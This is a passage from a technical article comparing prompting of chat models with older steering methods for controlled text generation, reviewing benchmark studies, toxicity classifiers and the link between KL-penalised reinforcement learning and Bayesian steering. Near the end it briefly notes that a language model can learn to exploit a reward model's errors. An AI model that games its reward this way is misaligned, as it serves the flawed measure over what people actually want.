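Steering helped on nontoxicity. Unsteered base Mistral was rated 6.48 and the human texts 7.92, a gap of only 1.44 points. FUDGE closed 60 percent of that gap, NeuroLogic 69 percent and the plain request 96 percent. On sensationalism, the unsteered model was already within 0.16 points of the human texts, a gap too small to distinguish the methods.

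The ± figures in the paper, 0.43 for nontoxicity and 0.51 for positivity, are average standard deviations. They describe how much the scores vary and are not margins of error for the averages. The request's lead over NeuroLogic was smaller than the standard deviation on nontoxicity (0.38) but larger on positivity (0.58). Its leads over FUDGE were larger on both (0.51 and 0.62).

Whether the leads could be due to chance depends on which scores the standard deviations describe. If 0.43 is the spread across the 50 texts, each average has a standard error of 0.43 / √50, or 0.06, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.09. A lead of 0.38 would then be more than four standard errors. If 0.43 is the spread between the three raters' averages, the standard error of a difference is about 0.35, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

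The results for other models make chance a less likely explanation. For Mistral, Falcon and MPT models of similar size, the better kind of prompt beat every steering method on both nontoxicity and positivity, by between 0.33 and 0.64 points. However, only the Mistral test steered an instruction-tuned model. The Falcon and MPT tests compared prompting the tuned version with steering the base version.

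DExperts was not tested for nontoxicity or positivity on an instruction-tuned model. On Mistral Instruct, it was tested only for world news, sensationalism and excitement. For world news, it scored about the same as NeuroLogic on the attribute but lower on fluency, at 6.40 compared with 7.34 for NeuroLogic and 7.72 for the plain request.

The human scores come only from the paper's first author, and Ashok and Póczos present them as a rough stand-in for a competent writer. A prompt that matches these scores therefore does not necessarily match people in general. The first author also chose the settings for the steering methods by rating five outputs per setting on the sentiment task, so those settings may have suited the other attributes less well.

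Another task was to write a two-sentence ironic story from an idea posted on a web forum, which a base model can't reliably do. Steering the tuned model was impractical because FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours. Stories written from a plain request scored 7.65 for irony, compared with 7.91 for the author's.

### Exact counts

Prompting did much worse on length. With prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, Mistral Instruct stayed within a range of 1 to 10 words 78 percent of the time, but wrote exactly five words only 12 percent of the time and exactly ten words 14 percent. NeuroLogic, a steering method, did worse on all three, at 8, 3 and 9 percent respectively. On two other sets of prompts, NeuroLogic wrote exactly ten words more often than prompting did, but still less than a third of the time.

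Sentence counts were easier to control. When asked for exactly two sentences, Mistral Instruct wrote two in 92 percent of cases, while NeuroLogic did so every time. Mistral Instruct did better when the target was a single sentence, succeeding in 88 percent of cases compared with 50 percent for NeuroLogic.

The prompt's wording may have made the request harder to follow. In their printed template, Ashok and Póczos ask for "between" a lower and an upper number of words. If they also used it for exact counts, a request for five words would have read "between 5 and 5 words".

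They also report that no method produced a text with exactly one noun or exactly two verbs on any of five sets of prompts. On the same sets, nearly every text met the constraint of having no pronouns, even when the method only reranked drafts, which is hard to believe of ordinary English, especially short stories about people. A checking program that almost always counted zero nouns, verbs and pronouns would produce these results, so they probably come from a fault in the checker and are weak evidence about the models.

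### Twelve systems on shared prompts

Because every paper tests its method on different data with a different classifier, Lorandi and Belz selected control systems with published code and trained models, added two chat models, and ran all 12 systems again. For sentiment and topic, the systems continued 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story openings, 625 captions and 35 prompts from the PPLM paper. Three classifiers labelled each text, and the main score is the average of their accuracies.

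Prior CTG (2023) represents attributes as regions in a vector space and turns a point from the desired attribute's region into a prefix for GPT-2. DisCup (2022) uses a classifier to help train a prefix for each sentiment. The table lists the results for sentiment and topic, with the perplexity and SLOR of the sentiment texts. SLOR measures fluency, correcting for rare words, and higher scores are better.

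| System | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 74.6 | 12.01 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – | 117.5 | 11.43 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 98.9 | 11.55 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, request only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 46.8 | 12.93 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% | 1,481.5 | 12.63 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, request only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1,910.9 | 12.66 |
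| Falcon 40B Instruct, with examples | 65.8% | 39.0% | 4,326.4 | 11.65 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 29.9 | 12.90 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – | 17.0 | 13.23 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% | 128.8 | 10.69 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 64.9 | 11.92 |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% | – | – |

On sentiment, the best older systems and Llama 2 were within two points of each other, but the older systems were much smaller. Prior CTG needed 6.6 gigabytes of memory and 0.35 seconds per text, whereas Llama 2 needed 138 gigabytes and 1.9 seconds. Someone who needs only positive or negative text could therefore get about the same control with much less memory and time. On topic, the two best older systems were almost 30 points ahead of Llama 2.

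The length limit differed between methods: 20 tokens for DisCup and DExperts, 50 for Prior CTG, 100 for GeDi and the chat models, and 256 for CTRL. A longer text gives a classifier more evidence, and the limit also affects perplexity and measures of repetition.

### DExperts with its steering switched off

DExperts' score on the neutral web prompts fell from a published 95.4 percent to 50.5 percent. The published figure combines results for positive and negative targets. *DExperts* reports that 94.5 percent of texts were positive when the target was positive, and 3.8 percent were positive when the target was negative.

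A system that ignores the target scores about 50 percent, as plain GPT-2 did in PPLM's sentiment test. A method that steers badly could also score near 50 percent, but DExperts scored between 50.3 and 50.5 on all three classifiers.

The settings that Lorandi and Belz list in their appendix give a likely reason. They list a control strength of α = 0.0 for DExperts, and with this value its formula becomes

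p′ = softmax( z + 0 · (z⁺ − z⁻) ) = softmax(z)

which is plain GPT-2. The expert and the anti-expert have no effect. The original sentiment test used α = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. The 0.0 could be a misprint, but a score this close to chance suggests that it is the value they ran.

The 50 percent is therefore almost certainly a score for unsteered GPT-2. Other researchers have found that DExperts has a real effect. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, three classifiers labeled between 83 and 95 percent of its texts positive. In *ReproHum #0927-3* (2024), which repeated the original human evaluation, raters scored DExperts better on toxicity and fluency than the original raters had, although the baselines' scores also improved.

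Another system, Multi CTG, may have failed in a similar way. When the target combined a sentiment and a topic, it got the sentiment right 50.1 percent of the time, the topic 24.9 percent and both 12.5 percent. With two sentiments and four topics, guessing would give 50, 25 and 12.5 percent.

The DExperts error also affects Lorandi and Belz's broader conclusion that published results may misrepresent what the systems can do. They cite a correlation of only 0.31 between eight of their scores and the published ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the DExperts pair, the correlation rises to about 0.74. That is much closer agreement, although seven pairs are too few for a firm estimate and some large differences remain, such as BOLT's fall from 80 to 65 percent on sentiment.

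### Topics that some systems never attempted

The topic test has four targets: world, sports, business, and science and technology. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no word lists for the first three, so their scores cover only science and technology, which was generally the easiest topic for the systems. PPLM's score of 72.1 percent is therefore not evidence that it controls topics better than Llama 2, which scored 55.6 percent across all four. A fair comparison would use only Llama 2's texts on science and technology.

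CTRL had no code for world news, and some of its codes matched the other topics poorly. It used "Fitness" for sports, and "Finance" and "Legal" for business. A classifier may not label a text about weight training as sports news, even if the text follows the "Fitness" code perfectly.

GeDi and Prior CTG, by contrast, had these four topics as labels. All three topic classifiers were trained on the same four categories from AG News, a collection of news articles in which "World" means international news. Llama 2 was asked only for a fluent English text "with a World topic", which could just as well suggest travel or geography. Most systems did worst on World and business, but GeDi and Prior CTG did well on all four topics.

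The test thus measures how well a system reproduces the categories of AG News. This is a real form of control, but a user who wanted international news would probably ask for it by that name. When Ashok and Póczos asked for a text "about World events", their raters scored the results slightly higher than the human texts.

### When the classifiers disagree

The ranking at the top of the sentiment table depends on the classifier. GeDi ranks first under two of the three, versions of DistilBERT and T5 trained on film reviews, with 95.0 and 97.6 percent. It scores 81.0 percent under the third, a DeBERTa trained on Yelp reviews, and ranks behind Prior CTG, Llama 2 and DisCup.

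When DeBERTa labelled a human-written Yelp review positive, it was nearly always right, but it missed 27 percent of the positive reviews. The other two classifiers missed 12 and 3 percent. GeDi was almost perfect at writing negative texts but had more trouble with positive ones, so a classifier that often misses positive text would lower its score in particular.

None of the three classifiers is independent of the methods it scored. The DeBERTa classifier comes from the researchers who built Prior CTG, the method it ranked first. The two classifiers that rated GeDi more highly were trained on film reviews, as was the model that guides GeDi. If a majority vote decides each label, GeDi rises to 97.4 percent and overtakes Prior CTG for first place. Lorandi and Belz preferred to average the scores because DeBERTa agreed least with the other two and would often be outvoted. Llama 2's scores varied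 less, from 89.3 to 92.3 percent.

In the topic evaluation, PPLM and CAT-PAW were tested only on science and technology, and both scored higher under DeBERTa than under the other two classifiers. PPLM scored 81.9 percent under DeBERTa and 68.6 and 65.9 percent under the others, while CAT-PAW gained at least 14 points. Llama 2, Falcon and Prior CTG were tested on all four topics and scored lower under DeBERTa. DeBERTa probably labels too many texts as science and technology, which would raise scores only for systems tested on that topic alone.

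### How fluent the chat models were

Some of the chat models' texts look broken when judged by perplexity. On sentiment, Falcon with a plain request had a perplexity of 1,911, more than 60 times PPLM's 29.9, but their SLOR scores were close, at 12.66 and 12.90. Across all systems, perplexity and SLOR were almost uncorrelated on this task (−0.07). Without the chat models, the correlation was −0.98, which means the two measures agreed almost perfectly, since lower perplexity and higher SLOR are both better.

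Lorandi and Belz attribute the difference to SLOR's correction for rare words. A few extreme texts could also explain it, as they probably do for PPLM's high mean perplexity in the *DExperts* test. If one text in a hundred had a perplexity of 190,000 and the rest had 30, the mean would be close to Falcon's. Because SLOR uses logarithms, that text would lower the average SLOR by only about 0.09 if its words were as common overall as those in the other texts. Median perplexities would show which explanation is right.

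Llama 2 with a plain request ranked first or second for fluency, as measured by SLOR, on all four tasks: sentiment, topic, keywords, and sentiment combined with topic. The systems that controlled sentiment slightly better than Llama 2, Prior CTG, DisCup and GeDi, ranked in the lower half for fluency. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the specialised systems were better on all measures.

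Repetitive text can still get a high SLOR. CTRL had by far the highest SLOR on topic control, 14.98, but its text was the least varied. Only 4 percent of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 62 percent for GeDi, though this difference is partly due to CTRL's longer texts.

Control and fluency also conflicted in the keyword task, where each text had to include four words, such as "meteor", "planet", "satellite" and "astronaut". C-BART, which builds a sentence by inserting and replacing words around the keywords, included all four every time. Llama 2 included at least one in 90 percent of its texts but all four in only 28 percent. Its texts were more fluent, however, with a SLOR of 13.17 compared with 9.75 for C-BART. ChatGPT had a much better keyword score in the test by Sun and colleagues, perhaps partly because the task was easier. It could write any sentence that used the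 words and did not have to start from a fixed opening.

### Examples that taught the wrong lesson

Worked examples lowered both chat models' scores on sentiment and topic, and Lorandi and Belz conclude that examples do not help with these tasks. But for the web openings, which made up most of the test, the examples were poor. Neither the positive nor the negative example expressed any sentiment. The positive one said that recent tectonic activity is connected to the cooling of the Moon's interior, and the negative one was about a test object a quarter the size of a sail that a company plans to fly.

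A model that learned from these examples would write neutral text for both targets. A classifier with only two labels would then be right about half the time, and Falcon fell toward that level, from 79.8 to 65.8 percent. The examples for the story openings were better. One at least had an unhappy outcome, in which a clumsy girl trips over the ball and fails to get into the soccer team.

Ashok and Póczos found that prompting with real examples of positive text slightly raised the positivity scores of Falcon and MPT but lowered Mistral's. Sun and colleagues found that examples clearly improved topic and sentiment results for every model they tested. This evidence doesn't support a general rule against using examples in prompts.

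The scoring may also have helped Llama 2 a little. Lorandi and Belz removed the request from its output but kept everything after it. If a reply began with a remark like "Here is a text with a positive sentiment", the classifiers scored that remark, including the name of the target, as part of the text.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest because they tested mostly different methods. Ashok and Póczos compared prompting with FUDGE, NeuroLogic and DExperts, but not with Prior CTG, GeDi or DisCup, which performed best in Lorandi and Belz's study. Lorandi and Belz left out FUDGE and NeuroLogic. DExperts is the only steering method in both studies, and in one of them its steering was apparently off. Both results can therefore hold, with prompting outperforming FUDGE and GeDi outperforming prompting.

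The studies also differed in the models they compared. Ashok and Póczos compared prompting and steering on models of the same size, which isolates the effect of the method. Lorandi and Belz compared chat models of 40 and 70 billion parameters with systems built mostly on GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion. Their comparison is closer to a practical choice between existing systems, but it can't show how well GeDi would work on Llama 2, or how much of Llama 2's sentiment control comes from its size.

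On sentiment, a plain request did about as well as the best alternative in both studies, slightly better in one and slightly worse in the other. The tasks differed slightly, since Ashok and Póczos asked only for positive text, while Lorandi and Belz also asked for negative text. Only Ashok and Póczos tested toxicity, so it can't explain the disagreement between the studies.

The results really conflict on topic, where the studies used different judges and prompts. In Ashok and Póczos, crowd workers rated how well a text fitted "World News" on a ten-point scale, so a travel report or a piece about a charity abroad could still get a middling score. In Lorandi and Belz, classifiers assigned each text one of four categories, and any category other than the requested one counted as a complete failure. These classifiers were trained on news articles but also labelled continuations of captions and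 story openings. The vaguer request to the chat models made a mismatch more likely. Having people rate the texts from Lorandi and Belz, or running their classifiers on the texts from Ashok and Póczos, would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

### Untested combinations and newer models

Neither study reports results for combining a request with a steering method. For example, asking Mistral Instruct for positive text while also applying FUDGE might work better than either alone. The studies also did not test long lists of constraints, and the ironic stories were the only everyday chat requests they included. The steering methods were too slow to write those stories.

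All the chat models in these comparisons date from 2022 or 2023, so their failures at exact word counts, keywords and topics are weak evidence about current models. In planning, a related field where a model has to find a sequence of actions that solves a puzzle, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, while GPT-5 performed about as well as the specialised planning programs used as baselines. Planning is a different task from controlling text, but the change shows how quickly a comparison between general and specialised systems can go out of date.

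## Why the methods did not carry over to chat models

When Ashok and Póczos steered a chat model, it scored lower than the same model given a plain request. People who want a cheerful or polite reply also now usually ask for one instead of loading a classifier. These two facts may need different explanations. High computing costs, for example, can discourage people from using a method but can't make its output less positive.

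### A data set for every attribute

A steering method needs examples of text with and without the attribute. Researchers can collect these for sentiment or toxicity, but a chat user may ask for "a reply my landlord can't misread", and nobody has labelled data for that. Chen and colleagues note that the older methods take the attribute as a discrete variable, chosen from a fixed list, while instructions are free text in which the same attribute may appear as an adjective, a noun or a whole clause.

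Labelled data also fix the definition of an attribute. According to Ashok and Póczos, virtually all research on avoiding toxicity used classifiers trained on comments from the same Jigsaw competition. Anyone who defined toxicity slightly differently would have to relabel the comments.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle than it seems, since about 650 toxic comments were enough for a useful anti-expert in *DExperts*. Ashok and Póczos avoided hand labelling by having GPT-3.5 label generated texts from a description of the attribute. They suggest that this would work for attributes as specific as the style of a British rapper. But the procedure requires thousands of generated texts and a training run before the first reply. It also needs a model that already understands the description, and anyone who has such a model can put the description in the prompt instead.

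The need for labelled data is a good explanation of why chat users ask for the attributes they want in words, though nobody in these studies measured how much it limited the methods. It doesn't explain the low scores, because Ashok and Póczos made new training data for every attribute they tested, and steering still did worse than asking the model in words.

### Classifiers trained on other kinds of text

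Domain shift occurs when a classifier is trained on one kind of text and then applied to another. Abusive comments tend to contain insults, and a classifier that has learned to detect insults will miss a chat user's polite request for something abusive.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this on 10,166 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot. About 7 percent of the messages were toxic. The researchers trained versions of the same type of classifier, RoBERTa, on several older toxicity data sets and on half of their own, then tested each version on the other half. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic messages the classifier flags, and F1 combines the two.

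| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with AI systems) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| Six older data sets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| Messages to Vicuna | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

The Jigsaw comments, the usual training data for steering away from toxicity, gave one of the weakest results. The combined dataset did worse than ConvAbuse alone, so adding more data of the wrong kind didn't help.

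Perspective did worse still, finding only 2.7 percent of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7. The problem is less severe for steering, which uses the score itself rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Lin and colleagues found that messages with higher Perspective scores were more likely to be toxic. In a trial, a threshold of about 0.04 missed only one of 48 toxic messages. A classifier can therefore steer text in the right direction even if its scores are far too low.

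These were users' messages, but steering changes the model's replies. *Llama Guard* (2023) has results for replies. Its safety classifier, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, scored 0.953 on its own test set of replies, compared with 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.699 for Perspective. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. About 53 percent of the replies in the data are unsafe, so random scores would get about 0.53, not far below Perspective's result.

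Part of this gap comes from different definitions of harm. Llama Guard has categories for criminal planning and illegal weapons, which Perspective lacks. But Perspective also scored lower on violence and hate, which is closer to its purpose (0.558, compared with 0.835 for Llama Guard). Even there, Llama Guard had an advantage, because the same people labelled its training data and the test set under the same rules.

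The evidence for domain shift is weaker for sentiment. Ashok and Póczos point out that researchers trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews and used them on text that resembled chat or news, but they don't measure the effect. The results in *DExperts* suggest that the effect need not be large, because 94 percent of the continuations of neutral web openings were positive when the experts were trained on film reviews. However, web text isn't chat, and comparing two experts removes some of the influence of film reviews in a way that a single classifier can't.

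Domain shift can also be reduced. Llama Guard takes its list of forbidden categories in the prompt, so a developer can change the list without retraining. On OpenAI's moderation data, describing OpenAI's categories in the prompt raised Llama Guard's score from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier. Ashok and Póczos reduced the shift by training their classifiers on the output of the model they were steering. Domain shift is sometimes severe, but steering lost to prompting even in a test designed to avoid it.

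### Quotation, negation and conditions

Reweighting methods multiply the probability of each token by a factor, or equivalently add a number to its logit. Critics object that an attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, can't be found by adding up scores for its words. For example, a polite refusal may have to quote a customer's words "useless" and "disgrace", but a method that steers towards positive text will make both words less likely. Similarly, "No one deserves to die" contains a threatening phrase but isn't a threat, and "I would be furious if you had lied" doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

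The addition itself isn't the problem. By the chain rule, the comparison of two experts on a whole text is always a sum over its tokens:

log( p⁺(x) / p⁻(x) ) = Σₜ log( p⁺(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / p⁻(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Each term depends on all the earlier text, so ideal experts would detect that a quotation had begun and give "useless" a ratio close to 1. The sum gives the wrong result if the terms ignore the context, as with PPLM's word lists, or if the experts have learned to react to keywords. Order is also a problem because, in "'Useless', he wrote, but he was wrong", the experts have to score "useless" before the correction appears.

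Many classifiers react to keywords. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of 3,728 short test cases, sorted by type, for hate speech classifiers. The table shows the share of cases that Perspective's identity attack score classified correctly in December 2020.

| Type of sentence | Hateful? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | yes | 100.0% |
| Hate by negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | yes | 96.4% |
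| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | no | 3.8% |
| Criticism that quotes a hateful statement | no | 15.6% |
| Criticism that refers to a hateful statement | no | 18.4% |

Perspective scored 96.4 percent on hate expressed by negation, but this doesn't show that it handled negation, because it also labelled almost all the harmless negated sentences hateful. Two BERT classifiers trained on tweets also failed on the harmless sentences, getting only 12 to 13 percent right. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, got 96.2 percent of them right, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it recognised just 9 percent of the hateful cases.

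The errors are less frequent in more natural text. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested expert-written replies to hateful posts, which often repeat part of the post in order to reject it. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent. GPT-4 also missed fewer of the hateful posts (20 percent, compared with 37 percent for Perspective). So a general language model does better but has the same weakness. When asked directly whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 mistook 20 percent of the mentions for uses. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the models' errors, but a classifier that takes no prompt can't be corrected this way.

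These classifiers read complete sentences, so their mistakes don't come from adding up token scores. The mistakes show that labelled data often teach a classifier to associate certain words with an attribute, and experts trained on similar data probably learn the same associations. Nobody in these studies steered a model and counted how often the steering spoiled a quotation or a negation. HateCheck doesn't cover conditions, so for those the objection is supported only by reasoning.

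### Vocabularies and access to logits

DExperts adds the logits of three models token by token, which only works if all three use the same vocabulary. If token 500 were "good" in the large model and "ing" in the expert, adding their logits would raise the probability of "good" whenever the expert gave "ing" a high logit. Matching tokens by spelling only partly helps, because "unhelpful" may be one token in one model and two in another. GPT-2 came in several sizes with one vocabulary, so it was easy to make small experts for a large GPT-2, but a chat model may have no smaller model that shares its vocabulary.

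MuCoLa and BOLT, which use gradients to adjust a text, have an even stricter requirement. Their classifier must use the same embedding table as the language model, the list of vectors that represent its tokens. Ashok and Póczos wanted to include both methods in their comparison, but practical problems prevented it. The published training scripts didn't produce good classifiers of moderate size. A second copy of Mistral 7B worked reasonably well as a classifier, but they couldn't load several copies onto their machine at once.

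A classifier that reads ordinary text avoids the vocabulary problem, because a program can convert each candidate token to text before the classifier scores it. The method still needs the candidates and their probabilities, which a company that hosts a model may not provide. In 2021, OpenAI's service returned the 100 most likely tokens, which was enough for DExperts to steer a small GPT-3. But reweighting and any method that needs gradients are impossible with a service that returns only finished text.

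Restricted access can explain why outsiders don't steer hosted chat models, but it doesn't apply to the companies that run the models or to anyone using a model with downloadable weights. Ashok and Póczos tested models with downloadable weights, so restricted access can't explain their results for the methods they managed to run.

### The cost of each reply

An instruction adds perhaps ten tokens to the prompt, which the model processes once, while a steering method adds work to every token of every reply. A classifier that scores one text at a time has to run 40 times per token to compare 40 candidates. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested scoring models trained on human preferences. Generating a summary took 19.4 seconds with a model that scored each candidate separately and 2.99 seconds with one that scored them all in a single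 run. GeDi had already used single-run scoring in 2020.

The helper models can also add little computation. Two helpers, each with 1 percent of the main model's parameters, would add about 2 percent to the computation per token. When Ashok and Póczos used FUDGE, it took 14 hours to generate five very short stories, probably because the implementation was slow. If each story had 50 tokens, that would be more than three minutes per token, whereas the original FUDGE needed less than 0.03 seconds.

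The cost of steering is well measured, but it ranges from minor to prohibitive. It matters most to a company that serves many replies, because the company would pay for steering in every reply but for training only once.

### Are chat models too certain to steer?

Another explanation is that instruction tuning makes a model so sure of its next token that reweighting has little left to change. Take the same ratios of expert to anti-expert as in the earlier example, 1/3, 3 and 1, but let the base model put nearly all its probability on one token. With α = 1:

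| Token | Base probability | Expert / anti-expert | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.97 | 1/3 | 0.323 | 0.82 |
| nice | 0.02 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.15 |
| red | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The same ratios raised "nice" to 0.71 when the base probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Here they raise it only to 0.15, and "awful" is still by far the most likely token.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how concentrated the probabilities of real models are. For each token, they calculate the entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They average the entropy over a text and take the exponential:

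B = exp( average H per token )

They call B the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible choices at each step. A model that always chose between four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. For a single step, the probabilities in the table give 1.17, compared with 2.8 for the earlier, flatter example.

Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included news writing, stories and texts with banned words. They drew 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. Tuning typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the beginning of a reply, the reduction could reach a factor of 10, from 12 to 1.2, which is close to the toy example.

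Both training on example answers and reinforcement learning contribute to the narrowing. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor for stories at several stages of training. In one series of models, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example answers, and only to 2.17 after further training on human preferences. Training on example answers also had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but preference training had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version.

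Yang and colleagues tested whether chat models respond less to changes in how a program picks tokens, but not whether a low branching factor makes a model harder to steer toward an attribute. On science questions, they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding unlikely tokens. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fell from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, while that of the chat version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. The 8-billion-parameter chat model lost 20 percent of its accuracy, although the paper's summary puts the loss for tuned models below 10 percent. The base and chat versions had almost the same branching factor on these questions (1.31 and 1.28 for the large models at the lower temperature), so something else may explain much of the difference in stability.

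Some steps can also be uncertain even when the average branching factor is low. If nine tokens out of ten have only one possible choice and the tenth has six equally likely ones, the branching factor is 1.2. A steering method could still change the text substantially at the tenth token, for instance by choosing between "Unfortunately" and "Happily" at the start of a sentence.

Stronger steering can overcome a peaked distribution as well. With α = 3.2, the value that *DExperts* used for sentiment, the probability of "awful" in the table falls from 0.97 to 0.04 and that of "nice" rises to 0.95. Fluency suffers, because the base model gave "nice" a probability of only 0.02. But DExperts normally removes unlikely tokens before it reweights the rest, using a nucleus threshold of 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.97 is then the only one left, and changing α has no effect. This filtering protected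 GPT-2's fluency, but in a chat model it could prevent steering at many steps.

Ashok and Póczos came closest to a direct test by steering both the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B. For nontoxicity, raters gave FUDGE 7.38 on the base version and 7.35 on the chat version, and gave NeuroLogic 7.42 and 7.48. They conclude that the methods work about equally well on both kinds of model. However, these final scores don't show how much steering helped, because the paper has no scores for the unsteered chat version on this task. Compared with the reranked drafts, FUDGE gained 0.54 points on the base version and 0.79 on the chat version. For positive sentiment, it gained 0.22 on the base version but lost 0.18 on the chat version. Such small and inconsistent differences give little support to the idea that tuning blocked the steering.

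The concentration of probability is therefore well established, but its effect on attribute control is only plausible. Peaked probabilities may also mean that less steering is needed. If a user has asked for a cheerful reply and the model already gives a cheerful word 97 percent probability, steering is unnecessary at that step.

### The same goal, reached by training

None of these causes fully explains both facts. A different kind of explanation is that the aim of the older methods did carry over, but as part of training. This argument depends on the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues used for positive sentiment and OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the formula's ideal result has the same form as Bayes' rule.

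Let p be the original model, π the model in training and r(x) the reward for a text x. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) log( π(x) / p(x) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Since r(x) = β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σₓ π(x) log( π(x) / [ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] )

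The expression in square brackets isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all texts. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σₓ p(x) exp(r(x)/β), turns it into one:

π\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and notes that the result was already known in research on control as inference.

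With r(x) = log p(a | x) and β = 1, Z is p(a) and the result is Bayes' rule:

π\*(x) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

This is exactly the distribution that PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts try to approximate.

In the potato example, the harvest, the complaint and the praise had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier gave them 0.2, 0.05 and 0.9. Leaving the model unchanged gives J = −1.87. Always writing the praise gives the highest reward but a large penalty, so J = −2.41. The mixture from Bayes' rule, with 53, 7 and 40 percent, gives J = −1.49, the highest value of any mixture.

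The penalty makes the two goals match. Without it, the best strategy would be to always produce the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. PPLM had a related problem, in that it could produce repetitive text like "great great great", and it also tried to prevent this by staying close to the original model.

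Korbak and colleagues conclude that controlling a language model requires choosing a target distribution and, separately, a way to approximate it. Reinforcement learning approximates the target by adjusting the model's weights, while filtering, weighted decoding and PPLM leave the weights unchanged and try to sample from the target. Both approaches can fail because the approximation is poor or because the target is wrong, for example if the classifier mistakes a quotation for an insult.

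The difference is in when the work takes place. To sample from π\* one token at a time, a program needs

π\*(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · E[ exp(r(x)/β) | x₁ … xₜ ]

where E is the average over all the ways in which the original model might finish the text. Decoding-time methods have to estimate this average for the candidate tokens at every step. Training stores its effect in the weights, so that the tuned model's ordinary output approximates the whole product and generation needs no helper.

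The average is easy to get wrong. Rashid and colleagues give an example where one opening leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to 4. A helper that predicts the average reward scores the openings 0 and 4, so it ranks the second higher. But the formula averages exp(r/β), which at β = 1 is about 202 for the first opening and 55 for the second. If both openings were equally likely to begin with, exact sampling would produce the first nearly four times as often. A helper trained only to score finished texts can be even less reliable, since *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that its scores for unfinished texts may be arbitrary.

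Storing the result in the weights also has a disadvantage, because β and the reward are fixed once training ends, whereas a user can change α in DExperts from one reply to the next. Instruction tuning avoids this because its reward also depends on the request, so the attribute becomes something like "an answer to this request that people would prefer".

The formulas match exactly only for the ideal result, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early, once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues add that their account doesn't explain some regularities in how reward grows during training and offers little help in choosing settings such as β. The reward model also only approximates what people want, and a language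 model can learn to exploit its errors, just as a steering method can exploit a classifier's.

Reinforcement learning is also only one part of instruction tuning. InstructGPT first learned from example answers that people had written, and this stage resembles CTRL more than PPLM. Both CTRL and InstructGPT learned to predict text that follows a description of what is wanted, but InstructGPT's description was a request in the user's own words instead of one of about fifty codes.

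## Later forms of these methods in chat models (2023 to 2026)

CTRL's method of putting a label in front of training text remained useful after instruction tuning. Its control codes recorded which website a text came from, while newer labels rate the text itself, often one sentence or reply at a time.

### Tags for good and bad sentences

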